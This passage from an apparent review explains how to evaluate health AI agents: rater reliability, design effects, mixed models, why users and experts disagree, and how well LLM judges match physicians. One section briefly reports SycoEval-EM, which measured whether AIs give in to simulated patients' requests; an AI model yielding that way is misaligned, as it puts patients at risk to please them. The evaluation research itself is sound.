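| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 2 |

A study has to do this calculation for each question it asks raters, because reliability varies a lot from question to question. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three evaluators rated chatbots' answers about recovery from back surgery. The single-rater ICC for overall quality was 0.52, and averaging the three raters raised it to 0.77. For patient safety, it was 0.25 for one rater and 0.49 for the average. Three raters were enough to reach 0.75 for overall quality, but safety would have needed ten.

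Readers can easily mistake an average-rater ICC for a single-rater one. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for medical AI, reports an ICC of 0.43 for agreement between clinicians, but its methods section shows that this is the reliability of the average of two clinicians' ratings. The single-rater value is about 0.27, so a researcher who misread the figure would recruit four raters per item when nine were needed.

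Borgohain and Mariathas contrast this ICC of 0.43 with their own figure of 2.4%, but the two measure different things. The ICC is the share of variation due to what the clinicians rated, so higher is better, while the 2.4% is the share due to who did the rating, so lower is better. The closest HealthBench equivalent of a single-rater ICC is the kappa of about 0.36.

#### Planning from a pilot

Researchers can estimate the single-rater ICC in a pilot. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawing, has people rate 30 drawings for creativity and for how recognisable they are. It then calculates the number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.75 on each question and uses the larger number, up to 25.

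Small pilots give uncertain estimates. In the back surgery study, the single-rater ICC for accuracy was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.39. A study would need five raters if the true ICC were 0.39, but 22 if it were 0.12. It is safer to plan for an ICC below the pilot's best estimate.

The pilot should also include conversations from every agent. The two groups of physicians in *ClinConsensus* agreed much more on some models than others. Their agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect, fell below 0.6 in about 5% to 7% of cases for the three models they agreed on most, but in more than 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. A pilot with only one of these models would have given a misleading picture of agreement on the others.

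#### More raters or more conversations?

A study with a budget for 600 expert ratings could have three experts rate each of 200 conversations or collect a single rating for each of 600. Research on this choice seems contradictory.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, for the same total number of machine translation ratings, the ranking of systems was more stable with one rater per document than with two raters per document and half as many documents. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found in simulations that even five to ten ratings per item were often too few, and that collecting up to 100 ratings per item could be a better use of a fixed budget than rating more items.

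The two studies estimated different things. For comparing agents' average scores, adding conversations helps more than adding raters per conversation, because new conversations reduce the noise from both conversations and raters. Homan and colleagues tested how closely models reproduced people's ratings of each item. That requires knowing what people think of each item, which takes many raters per item. The same applies to checking an automatic judge against physicians.

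Different combinations of raters and prompts can be about equally reliable. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) separates the variation due to raters, writing tasks and their combinations, then predicts the reliability of other designs. One human rater with four prompts per type of task reached the target, as did two raters with two prompts.

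In a comparison of health agents, a sensible compromise is to have one expert rate most conversations and three or more rate a random subset. The subset shows how far the experts agree, and the rest widens the range of conversations rated. Each expert should rate a similar number of conversations from every agent, so that a strict expert does not lower one agent's average more than the others'.

This compromise is less suitable if the study will use the scores of individual conversations, for example to see whether experts and users favour the same ones. Noisy expert scores would weaken the correlation between expert and user scores.

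### Why ratings are not independent

In the full Personal Health Agent test, 20 lay readers each rated all 150 scripts, producing 3,000 ratings. These ratings contain far less information than ratings of 3,000 different scripts would, because 20 people reading the same bad script will mostly give it low marks.

The *design effect* measures the loss. With *m* ratings per script and an ICC of ρ, it is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If *m* were 20 and the ICC were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. For estimating the average score, the 3,000 ratings would then be worth 3,000 / 6.7, or about 450, independent ratings.

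Recruiting more readers would hardly help. Even with unlimited readers, the 150 scripts could never yield the equivalent of more than 500 independent ratings (150 / 0.3). If three people had read each of 1,000 scripts, the same number of ratings, 3,000, would have been equivalent to 1,875 independent ones.

Ratings by the same reader also resemble one another. If differences in the readers' strictness accounted for another 10% of the variation, the 3,000 ratings would provide only as much information as about 140 independent ones. Strictness matters less when every reader rates all the agents being compared, because a strict reader marks them all down. A reader's taste for one agent's style would still affect the comparison.

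Ignoring these links makes results look more certain than they are. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used real safety ratings to simulate comparisons between two models. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one measure was 0.019 when the simulation ignored which ratings came from the same person and 0.045 when it accounted for this. In another dataset, where people had rated online comments in batches, detecting a difference on the same measure took 2,500 ratings instead of 500 when the simulation accounted for the batches.

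#### Mixed models

A *mixed model* allows for these links. A simple one for this kind of study treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average for the agent + rater's strictness + difficulty of the case + rater's taste for that agent + remaining noise

In a mixed model, the agents' averages are *fixed effects*, the quantities researchers want to compare. The effects of raters and cases are *random effects*, which the model treats as samples from a wider population. The uncertainty in the result then reflects the numbers of raters and cases, as well as the number of ratings. For yes/no criteria, a logistic mixed model estimates the odds of a "met" label in the same way.

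The model needs to include each rater's taste for particular agents. Otherwise, it assumes that all raters prefer one agent to another by the same amount, and 93 choices made by three coaches could be treated as almost as much evidence as one choice from each of 93 coaches.

With only three or four raters, a mixed model can barely estimate how much raters in general differ. Researchers should therefore show each rater's results separately and repeat the analysis leaving out one rater at a time.

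In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters compared simulated hearing consultations by an AI and by human audiologists. Agreement between single raters was only moderate, but all four preferred the AI, and its lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points whichever rater was left out. Raters can therefore reveal a large, consistent difference even when their individual ratings are noisy.

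The study's p-value of less than 10⁻²⁰ is much weaker evidence than it appears, because it treats 115 pairs of ratings from four people as independent. For judging what other raters would prefer, the sample size is four, and if each rater were equally likely to favour either side, all four would favour the AI one time in 16.

#### Testing many questions

Rubrics with many items also make false positives more likely. If a study compares two equally good agents on 19 independent items, there is a 62% chance that at least one difference will be significant at the usual 5% level.

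The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 19 items, a p-value would have to be below 0.0026 to count as significant. This is stricter than necessary when the items overlap, as rubric items usually do. A more lenient option is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This suits an exploratory study looking for items worth testing again.

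Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement rates across medical specialties. An overall test found that the rates varied (p = 0.005), but none of the 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Without correction, about 15 pairs would appear significant by chance even if all specialties had the same rate. Vascular surgery had the highest disagreement rate, 31.8%, but this was based on only 44 cases.

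Running fewer tests is better still. Researchers can name one main question for users and one for experts before the study begins, and present everything else as exploratory.

### Is disagreement an error or information?

Many studies, with good reason, treat disagreement as noise and replace individual ratings with an average or majority vote. Raters skim and misread, and if two physicians disagree about whether a reply tells the user to call an ambulance, one of them is wrong. The near-perfect agreement in *SycoEval-EM* shows that physicians can be very consistent when they know exactly what to look for. Developers also have to decide whether to release an agent, and a spread of opinions does not settle that decision.

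Disagreement between raters can be treated as information because it often has a cause worth finding. Rein and colleagues investigated why clinicians disagreed about whether replies recognised a crisis. The clinicians agreed slightly less when users stated their distress openly (74.0%) than when they only implied it (79.3%), so subtle messages did not explain the disagreement. Agreement was no higher on criteria that quoted the user's words. The researchers concluded that the instructions had not made clear whether a reply must name the crisis or only act on it. Averaging the ratings would have hidden this flaw in the rubric.

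Low agreement can also be a sign that a rater is poorly matched to the task. When three physicians compared simulated patients for *Think Like a Doctor*, Fleiss' kappa was −0.06, slightly below the level expected by chance. One of them, a specialist in digestive diseases, had marked 22 of the 41 pairs as "comparable", mostly in cases outside that field. The three physicians agreed far more on the other 19 pairs.

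In HealthBench, physicians did not disagree more when the medicine was genuinely uncertain. This counts against a third view, that medical uncertainty is the general explanation for their disagreement. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained, though, so differences in values could still play a large part. For example, one physician may accept a small risk of missing an illness to spare many people an unnecessary trip to hospital, while another would not.

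A study should report any disagreement that remains once both raters have the same facts, understand the criterion in the same way and have had a chance to correct slips. If these steps resolve the disagreement, it came from rater error or a fault in the rubric. To tell whether a disagreement can be resolved, researchers need to keep the individual ratings and ask raters for their reasons.

Majority votes are especially risky for safety. Suppose each of three physicians has a 40% chance of noticing that the agent never asked the man with the decongestant tablets about his medicines. The chance that at least two notice is only 35%, so a majority vote would miss the problem more often than a single physician would. The chance that at least one notices is 78%. One safety concern should therefore be enough to trigger a review, although this produces more false alarms. If each physician wrongly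 flags 5% of safe conversations, about 14% of safe conversations will need a second look, ideally from an expert who has not seen the earlier ratings.

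## Why users and experts differ, and how to use both judgements

Users and experts would sometimes disagree even if they cared about the same things, because experts also disagree with each other. In an early test reported in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 mental health clinicians rated simulated chatbot conversations, and pairs of clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. A gap between users and experts needs further explanation only if it is wider than the gap between two experts, or if users consistently rate conversations higher, or consistently lower, than experts do.

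There are six main explanations. Several can be true at once, but each makes a prediction that researchers can check.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Ratings are noisy or near the top of the scale | The gap shrinks when several experts rate each conversation on questions that separate good from very good |
| The two groups answered different questions | The gap shrinks when both answer the same question |
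| The groups value different things | The gap remains when the question is the same |
| Users cannot see technical faults | An error lowers experts' ratings but not users' |
| Experts do not feel the conversation | Lay readers of the transcript rate it more like experts than like users |
| The experts helped to design the agent | Outside experts like it less |

### Noise and ceilings

Each rating mixes a stable opinion with passing influences, such as tiredness or a misread question. This noise widens the spread of both sets of ratings but does not make them move together, so the correlation between them comes out too low:

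observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of user ratings × reliability of expert ratings)

If the true correlation between expert and user judgements is 0.5, and their reliabilities are 0.43 and 0.6 respectively, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.43 × 0.6), or 0.25. With the same reliabilities, even a perfect true correlation would be observed as only 0.51.

This matters for the visit-preparation trial, in which Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between users' and physicians' judgements. They tested whether each correlation exceeded 0.30. With the reliabilities in the example, a true correlation of 0.5 would usually be measured as less than 0.30. The real reliabilities are unknown, because only one physician read each conversation and each user rated it once.

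The number of conversations made the test even harder to pass. The text of the trial's appendix does not report how many of the 272 physician-rated conversations also had a survey response. If users responded as often for these as for the rest, about 145 did, though people who finished a conversation were probably more likely to respond. To be significantly above 0.30 in a one-sided test at the 5% level, an observed correlation would have to reach about 0.39 with 272 pairs, or 0.42 with 145. With the reliabilities in the example, the true correlation would have to be roughly 0.8. The researchers also corrected for multiple tests, which raised the required correlation further.

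High scores also limit the correlation. Suppose physicians consider 94% of conversations safe and 74% of users feel prepared, which is close to the results for the structured agents. Even if every user with an unsafe conversation felt unprepared, most unprepared users would still have had a safe one, so the correlation between these two yes/no ratings could not exceed 0.43. The trial's correlations used the full five-point scale, which allows somewhat more variation.

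The null result reported by Tan and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that perceived helpfulness and clinical quality are independent dimensions. To support independence, a study would have to show that the correlation is close to zero, not just fail to show that it is above 0.30. With the same reliabilities, ruling out a true correlation above 0.2 would take about 370 paired conversations, even if the observed correlation were exactly zero. Having two or three physicians rate each conversation would reduce the noise and make it possible to measure.

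Applying the same formula to the coaching study raises the estimated agreement between users and coaches. Srinivas and colleagues reported ICCs of around 0.5 between users and the average of three coaches on three of the four questionnaires. If the coaches' average had a reliability of 0.69 and the users' ratings had a reliability of 0.6, noise alone would limit agreement to about 0.64, and an observed 0.5 would correspond to a true value of about 0.78. These estimates are rough because an ICC is not quite a correlation and the reliabilities are assumed. On motivational interviewing, the same correction raises the ICC from 0.25 to only 0.39, so noise does not easily explain the much lower agreement there.

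### Different questions

In the visit-preparation trial, physicians and users answered entirely different questions. For example, physicians judged whether the suggested topics were likely to distress the user, which users could have answered themselves if their survey had asked.

A study of messages from cancer patients shows how definitions can create a gap between user and expert judgements. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, collected 4,257 written consultations from 17 oncologists in China and had GPT-4 answer the patients' messages again. Three other oncologists and 20 cancer patients compared GPT-4's replies with the original oncologists' replies. GPT-4 received only the patients' side of each exchange, and the patients who had written the messages never saw its replies, so this was not a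 live conversation.

In the 1,893 consultations where the patient wanted help with a treatment decision, the oncologists rated 97.6% of GPT-4's replies and 96.9% of the physicians' as fully complete. The patient panel rated 88.1% of the physicians' replies as at least moderately complete, but only 64.7% of GPT-4's. The oncologists were looking for clinically significant omissions, while the patients were judging whether the reply dealt with everything the person had asked, so a reply could satisfy the oncologists without satisfying the patients.

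Users and experts can still differ when they use the same scale. Both panels rated empathy from "poor" to "excellent", and the table shows the share of replies that each panel rated in the top two categories.

| Purpose of the messages | Raters | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or results | Oncologists | 6.4% | 76.2% |
| Explaining symptoms or results | Patients | 61.6% | 56.8% |
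| Deciding on treatment | Oncologists | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Deciding on treatment | Patients | 70.3% | 16.9% |

Random noise cannot produce a reversal this large across thousands of ratings. The patients may have wanted something other than sympathetic phrases, such as a reply that engaged with their decision. They also rated only 50.7% of GPT-4's replies to these questions as at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93.3% of the physicians', and distrust may have lowered their empathy ratings. But there were only three oncologists, and each patient rated about 426 consultations without pay. The researchers removed only disclaimers and advice to see a doctor from GPT-4's replies, so raters may also have recognised its style.

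This reversal is unusual. In the review by Richter and colleagues, AI replies were rated significantly more empathetic than physicians' replies in five of six direct comparisons, some rated by patients and others by clinicians. Nearly all of this research concerns single replies. The review describes one study, on bowel disease, in which ChatGPT did worse on empathy in excerpts from multi-turn consultations. Agreement between patients and clinicians about single replies may therefore not extend to whole conversations.

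### Different values, or different patients in mind

*COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) added a third group, the developers. COACH is a system that gives lifestyle advice to people living with the effects of cancer, based on the sleep, mood and activities they record in a Dutch diary app. QUORUM is the researchers' method for evaluating it. Nineteen users each rated one reply about their own diary, six cancer information specialists rated 50 replies, and two developers checked individual statements in ten replies. These were also single replies rather than multi-turn conversations.

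Users and specialists were both positive overall, with most averages close to 4 out of 5. They differed most on tone, which users rated 4.32 and specialists 3.73. Some specialists found the replies condescending or too direct, and disliked the exclamation marks and motivational phrases. In 22 of their 79 remarks, specialists said the language was too difficult for readers with basic Dutch. Users did not share this concern, and some wrote that the reply was easy to understand.

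Ng and colleagues suggest that the users in their sample may have been better educated than the people the specialists usually deal with. If so, users and specialists may have valued clarity equally but had different readers in mind. Researchers can test this by asking experts whether the reply suits this user and, separately, whether it would suit most patients.

The difference in tone ratings is not conclusive, because the users and specialists rated different sets of replies. The specialists also hardly agreed on tone (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15), and their individual averages ranged from 3.00 to 4.12. Still, all six averages were below the users' 4.32, so one harsh rater cannot account for the gap.

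The visit-preparation trial offers some evidence that users and experts value different things. Users were more likely to feel prepared if the agent's suggested topics included things they could do for themselves. They were more confident of making the most of the visit if the agent covered practical arrangements, such as what to bring, or suggested discussing the cause of their condition. The physicians' rubric instead rewarded covering everything clinically relevant, so an agent could add many relevant points and still omit the one a user cares about. Tan and colleagues tested many such associations without correcting for multiple tests, so these findings are ideas for further research.

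### Faults that users cannot see

*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) used 100 questions from a German website where physicians answer patients. Sixty-four patients compared the physicians' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. Three specialists in the relevant field also rated each answer. As in the other reply studies, the patients and specialists judged written answers and did not hold conversations themselves.

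The patients and the specialists both preferred ChatGPT to the website's physicians. For empathy, patients rated ChatGPT 4.18 out of 5 and the physicians 2.70, while specialists rated them 4.49 and 3.07. Both groups also found ChatGPT's answers more useful.

Specialists and patients disagreed about 16 ChatGPT answers that at least one specialist had marked as potentially harmful. The specialists rated these answers 3.93 for usefulness on average, compared with 4.59 for the others, but the patients rated them just as highly as the rest. Recognising the problem could take specialised knowledge, for example that gallstones larger than three centimetres are more likely to lead to cancer.

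This evidence is weaker than it first seems. For 15 of the 16 answers, only one of the three specialists had objected, so most specialists who read them did not report a danger either. The lower usefulness scores also include those from the specialist who objected. A better test would use errors that several experts had agreed on beforehand. The studies of deliberately wrong advice showed that lay readers catch some of these errors and miss others.

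Patients and physicians can also disagree about which answers are more accurate. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* compares ChatGPT's answers about bowel disease with doctors' answers. Physicians considered the doctors' answers more accurate, while patients favored ChatGPT's. Yet both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete, and neither saw a difference in overall quality. Patients who cannot check an answer may take completeness as a sign of accuracy.

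Users and experts can both miss some faults. The developers in the COACH study checked 66 claims about users' diaries and found that 21% did not match the data, often because the system had generalised from a weak pattern. The specialists could not have noticed this because privacy rules prevented them from seeing the diaries. The users could have checked, but their scores and comments gave little sign of the problem, and they rated how well the reply fitted their situation at 3.90. An agent that uses personal data therefore needs a separate check of its claims against the records, as well as ratings from users and clinicians.

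### Experts who were not in the conversation

In the clinic study of AMIE, Google's interviewing system, physicians were more positive than patients about the same chats. One possible reason is that the patients had to wait for replies, while the physicians reading the transcripts did not. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* reports considerable delays after the first 50 chats, which led the researchers to switch to a faster model.

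Another possible reason is that the patients knew about faults that some of the physicians overlooked. Before the patients rated the chat, the supervising physician went through it with them and corrected any errors. The study cannot separate these effects.

In the coaching study, users and coaches agreed least about motivation and belief in the person's ability to change, which fits the idea that experts miss part of the experience. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because lay readers and coaches in the full Personal Health Agent test disagreed sharply about the two baselines even though neither group had held the conversations.

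A clearer test would have direct users, lay readers and experts answer the same questions about the same conversations. Differences between lay readers and direct users would probably come from what the users had experienced or knew about themselves, while differences between lay readers and experts would probably come from expertise. None of the three Google studies included all three groups.

### Experts who helped to design the agent

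The panel of coaches whose advice shaped the coaching agents also influenced part of the rubric. Srinivas and colleagues interviewed the panel and drew six lessons, such as understanding the person's goal and asking for feedback. These lessons match the six questions that Heydari and colleagues later used to compare two of the agents. Three of the coaches later rated the conversations, so they were judging how well an agent followed advice from their own panel.

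The coaches' involvement may have raised some scores, but it does not account for the overall pattern. If it explained the whole gap, the coaches should have been more enthusiastic than the users on all six questions. They clearly were on two, those about encouragement and about understanding priorities and barriers. On empathy and active listening, which the panel had also recommended, they chose the agent slightly less often than the users did.

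A gap can also arise without such involvement. The physicians in the visit-preparation trial were independent, yet their ratings showed no significant correlation with the users'. The specialists in the COACH study had a stake because their organisation's website supplied the medical content, but they were more critical of tone than the users. The simplest precaution is to recruit experts who had no part in designing the agent or its rubric.

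### Three ways to combine the judgements

#### One average

Researchers can average the user and expert scores into a single number. This is easy to report, but high user ratings can then offset unsafe advice in an agent's score. Even with equal weights, one group may influence the result much more than the other.

In the Personal Health Agent test, lay readers' scores for the overall quality of the three systems ranged from 82.3% to 85.1%, and the coaches' from 65.2% to 84.8%. The coaches' range was seven times as wide, so a simple average of the two groups' scores would mostly reflect the coaches' opinion. Rescaling the scores to the same spread would give the groups equal influence, but would also magnify small differences between the lay readers' scores that may be due to chance.

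#### A safety threshold, then user preference

Alternatively, researchers can set a safety limit for the whole agent, like the 1% limit on critical errors suggested earlier. They exclude any agent whose expert ratings do not clearly show that it meets the limit, then choose the one users prefer from those that remain.

A trial needs enough data to show that an agent meets the limit. If the visit-preparation trial had required at least 95% of conversations to be safe, it could not have shown that either the control or the structured agents met that limit. The control had 96.4% safe conversations (95% confidence interval about 90% to 99%) and the structured agents had 93.7% (about 89% to 96%), so both intervals include values below 95%. The trial's safety measure would also be a poor basis for a limit, because a score of 3 out of 5 on a single part of the preparation was enough to count against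 a conversation.

The main weakness of this method is that it uses expert opinion only on safety. If two agents are both safe, users may choose the one that leaves out useful information. Researchers can reduce this risk by also setting a minimum for completeness.

#### A two-way table

Tan and colleagues called a conversation in their trial reliable if every rating of its safety and appropriateness was 4 or 5, and useful if every rating of its comprehensiveness and patient alignment was 4 or 5.

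| Physicians' ratings | Control | Structured agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and useful | 50.6% | 64.6% |
| Reliable but not useful | 38.6% | 23.8% |
| Useful but not reliable | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Neither | 10.8% | 9.0% |

The total share of reliable conversations was almost the same with the control (89.2%) and the structured agents (88.4%). The improvement came mainly from more of the reliable conversations also being useful. The 2.6% is only five conversations, all with the concise version of the agent. That is too few to show that the shorter replies were the cause, but those five are worth reading closely for a developer.

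Physicians made both judgements in the table, including the one about usefulness, so it contains no user ratings. To combine user and expert judgements, researchers need both for the same conversations. In the trial as a whole, 73.8% of users of the structured agents felt prepared, and physicians found 11.6% of the conversations they read unreliable. Even if both figures applied to the same set of conversations, anywhere from zero to 11.6% of all users could have had an unreliable conversation and felt prepared afterwards.

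A table with one judgement from each group would also suggest what to do next:

| | The user felt well served | The user did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts found it sound** | Use it as an example of what works | Check the length, tone and relevance |
| **Experts found a serious fault** | Investigate first, because the user may act on the advice | Correct the fault, then see what else the user disliked |

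The conversation with the man taking decongestants belongs in the lower left cell. He was delighted with it, so his rating alone would give the developer no reason to look at it again.

The threshold is the best of these methods for deciding whether to release an agent, because popularity cannot offset danger. The two-way table is better for improving an agent. A combined average adds little to either, and reporting each group's results separately, as Ng and colleagues did, is more informative. Even a single group's average can hide large differences between raters. The six specialists gave the correctness of COACH's advice an average of 4.02, but their individual averages ranged from 2.75 to 4.88.

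### Dividing the work at Fitbit

Researchers can ask different groups about different things. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google divided the evaluation work for an agent that answers questions about data from Fitbit watches.

| Group | What they contributed |
|---|---|
| 18 generalists with a university degree | Ratings of helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation |
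| 15 physicians and scientists | Ratings of safety and accuracy |
| Users of an experimental version | 383 survey responses, 20 diaries and 30 interviews |

The clinical raters had to assume that the user would believe the reply and act on it. They then rated how severe and how likely the resulting harm could be, and judged whether medical consensus supported or opposed the information. The generalists did not rate safety. Both groups can reasonably rate accuracy if each checks a different part. For example, generalists could compare numbers with the user's data while clinicians assess medical claims. Some of the clinical raters were employees, so they may have had a stake in the result.

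The generalists were meant to represent users, but Winslow and colleagues had not yet tested whether replies that generalists found helpful also satisfied users. Training may even make the generalists' ratings less likely to match users' satisfaction. Detailed guidelines raised the generalists' median agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.05 to 0.75, which helps them find faults consistently, but real users have no guidelines and want different things.

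About 13,300 people used the experimental version over five months, and their feedback revealed problems that the earlier tests had missed. Many did not know what to ask, which raters could not discover because they scored replies to prepared queries. Users also complained that the agent told them obvious things and ignored previous conversations. A user who gets much the same reply every week will find it less helpful than a rater might after seeing it once. The developers added memory to the next version.

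## What automatic judges can and cannot replace

Fifteen physicians and scientists could not have read every conversation that 13,300 people had with Fitbit's experimental agent. Developers therefore use automatic judges, which can score thousands of transcripts overnight. How much developers can trust the scores depends largely on what they ask the judges to do.

### How a language model scores a conversation

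Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and describe three stages: defining the task and the rubric, setting up the judge, and comparing its judgements with people's. The scoring itself usually works like this:

1. Researchers write a prompt with instructions, a question from the rubric and the permitted answers. They may add a few examples that experts have already scored.
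2. A program inserts the transcript and any background the judge needs, such as the user's blood test results. It marks where the transcript starts and ends, so that the judge is less likely to treat a sentence in it as an instruction.
3. The judge returns an answer in a fixed format, often with a short reason.
4. The program repeats this for every question and conversation, then adds up the scores.

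Even small technical choices, such as how to handle unreadable output from the judge, can affect the result. *ClinConsensus* counts the criterion as unmet, which lowers the agent's score. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions on difficult cases, instead records a judge failure and gives no score.

Researchers use automatic judges for three tasks, which differ in how much of the answer is in the transcript. The easiest is to check a criterion that an expert has written, such as whether the agent asked the man with the decongestant tablets about his medicines. The expert has already decided that the question matters, so the judge only has to check whether the agent asked it. To give an overall quality score, the judge must detect that the question is missing without being told to look for it, and rate how serious the omission is. The third task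 is to predict how the user felt. The man's satisfaction is easy to predict because he wrote that he finally knew what to do, but a user who stops replying may be satisfied or frustrated.

### Checking a judge against people

Physicians marked 77% of the criteria in HealthBench as met, so a judge that always answers "met" would agree with them 77% of the time.

The F1 score exposes this trick. For a given answer, such as "met", *precision* is the share of the judge's "met" answers that are right. *Recall* is the share of the criteria physicians marked as met that the judge also marks as met. F1 combines the two:

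F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge that always outputs "met" has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 for that answer, so its F1 is 0.87. Its F1 for "not met" is 0 because it never outputs that answer. The *macro-averaged* F1 is the average of the two, about 0.44, and gives both answers equal weight even if one is rare.

Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, tested five judges on 6,853 items from HealthBench, each consisting of a conversation, a reply and a criterion that physicians had labelled. The table covers the items on which physicians agreed, and its last column follows from the others. The criterion was met in 85.2% of these items, a higher share than in the full set, because physicians disagree most about failures.

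| Judge | Agreement overall | Agreement on met criteria | Agreement on unmet criteria | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0.46 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.64 |

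A judge that always answered "met" would have higher overall agreement than three of the five real judges. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because its share of "met" answers was closest to the physicians' and partly because other researchers can rerun the same model. Matching the overall share is a weak test by itself, since a judge that marked a random 77% of criteria as met would pass it.

The best judge depends on the purpose. Suppose an agent fails a criterion in 50 of 1,000 conversations and the judges make errors at the same rates as in Ren's test. GPT-5 would flag about 325 conversations, including 41 of the failures. Llama-4 Maverick would flag 57, including 22 of the failures. If the criterion concerns a dangerous omission and physicians have time to read 325 conversations, GPT-5 is the better choice, even though it has the lowest overall agreement and macro F1.

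The human labels also have to come from people with the relevant expertise. Ren's assistant answers questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, but according to *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), which describes the test data, the labels came from HealthBench's physicians, not midwifery specialists. The test therefore cannot show how closely any of the judges would match midwives.

Many studies do much less to check their judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies. Thirteen used no human experts to validate the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only 13 of the 49 tested for any kind of bias, and none checked whether the judge's scores stayed stable over time.

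### Checking an expert's criterion

Automatic judges can match physicians closely when the rubric specifies exactly what to look for. In *SycoEval-EM*, a panel of three judges decided by majority vote whether an AI had given in to a simulated patient. The panel's kappa was 0.96 with one physician and 0.94 with the other, about the same as between the two physicians. The conversations were multi-turn, so a judge can follow a whole exchange if the question is clear.

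The same test also shows that agreement can be high even when the panel never uses one of the rubric's categories. One physician put 5.3% of the conversations in the category for AI replies that avoided the request, and the other put 10.5% there, but the panel put none there.

Judges have also done well with real patients' questions. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, the judge and physicians sorted patients' conversations with an AI about surgery into four categories. They agreed in 93.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85.

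Broadly worded criteria make automatic judging harder. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which covers replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, describes an earlier mental health study in which automatic judges and people agreed very little. It suggests that a ten-point scale and overly broad criteria may have caused the low agreement. The review *Artificial Authority* concludes that automatic judges can approximate clinicians' ratings when the criteria describe observable features. It adds that human raters disagree about subtler matters such as harm and empathy, which limits how accurate any judge can be.

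Automatic judges can be more lenient than a strict clinician about whether a reply shows appropriate uncertainty when important information is missing. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the stricter clinician accepted 52% of a sample of 50 replies, while four judges accepted 14 to 32 percentage points more. A lenient judge could easily accept a fault like the one in the invented conversation, where the agent advised the man without knowing about his medicines. An explicit criterion about medicines would leave less room for leniency.

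### Scoring overall quality

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges and six clinicians rate answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The rubric had 11 criteria, each with a five-point scale. The researchers considered a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

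Claude 4.1 Opus came closest to the clinicians, with equivalent scores on four of the 11 criteria, while GPT-OSS was equivalent on none. GPT-5 scored answers too harshly on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro too leniently on eight. The clinicians saw potential demographic bias in some answers, but nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score on this criterion. The judges had only simple instructions, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed ones, such as ones that include Rwandan clinical guidelines, might narrow the gap.

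Results also vary with the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with physicians who had scored written answers to medical cases. The table shows how often physicians agreed with each other, and how often the best of three leading commercial models agreed with physicians.

| Task | Physicians with each other | Best commercial model with physicians |
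|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Clinical reasoning in NEJM Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency cases from a Boston hospital | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Deciding how to manage a patient | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The table makes the judges look better than they are, because it shows only the best model for each task, chosen after the results were known. No single model matched the physicians on all five tasks. On the "landmark" cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. All the tasks concern clinical reasoning about written cases, so the percentages may not apply to consumer conversations.

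Omissions are especially hard for judges to assess without a specific criterion. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could tell complete answers to patients' questions from incomplete ones. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On 540 clinician-reviewed answers about mental health and pregnancy, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. To find 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers.

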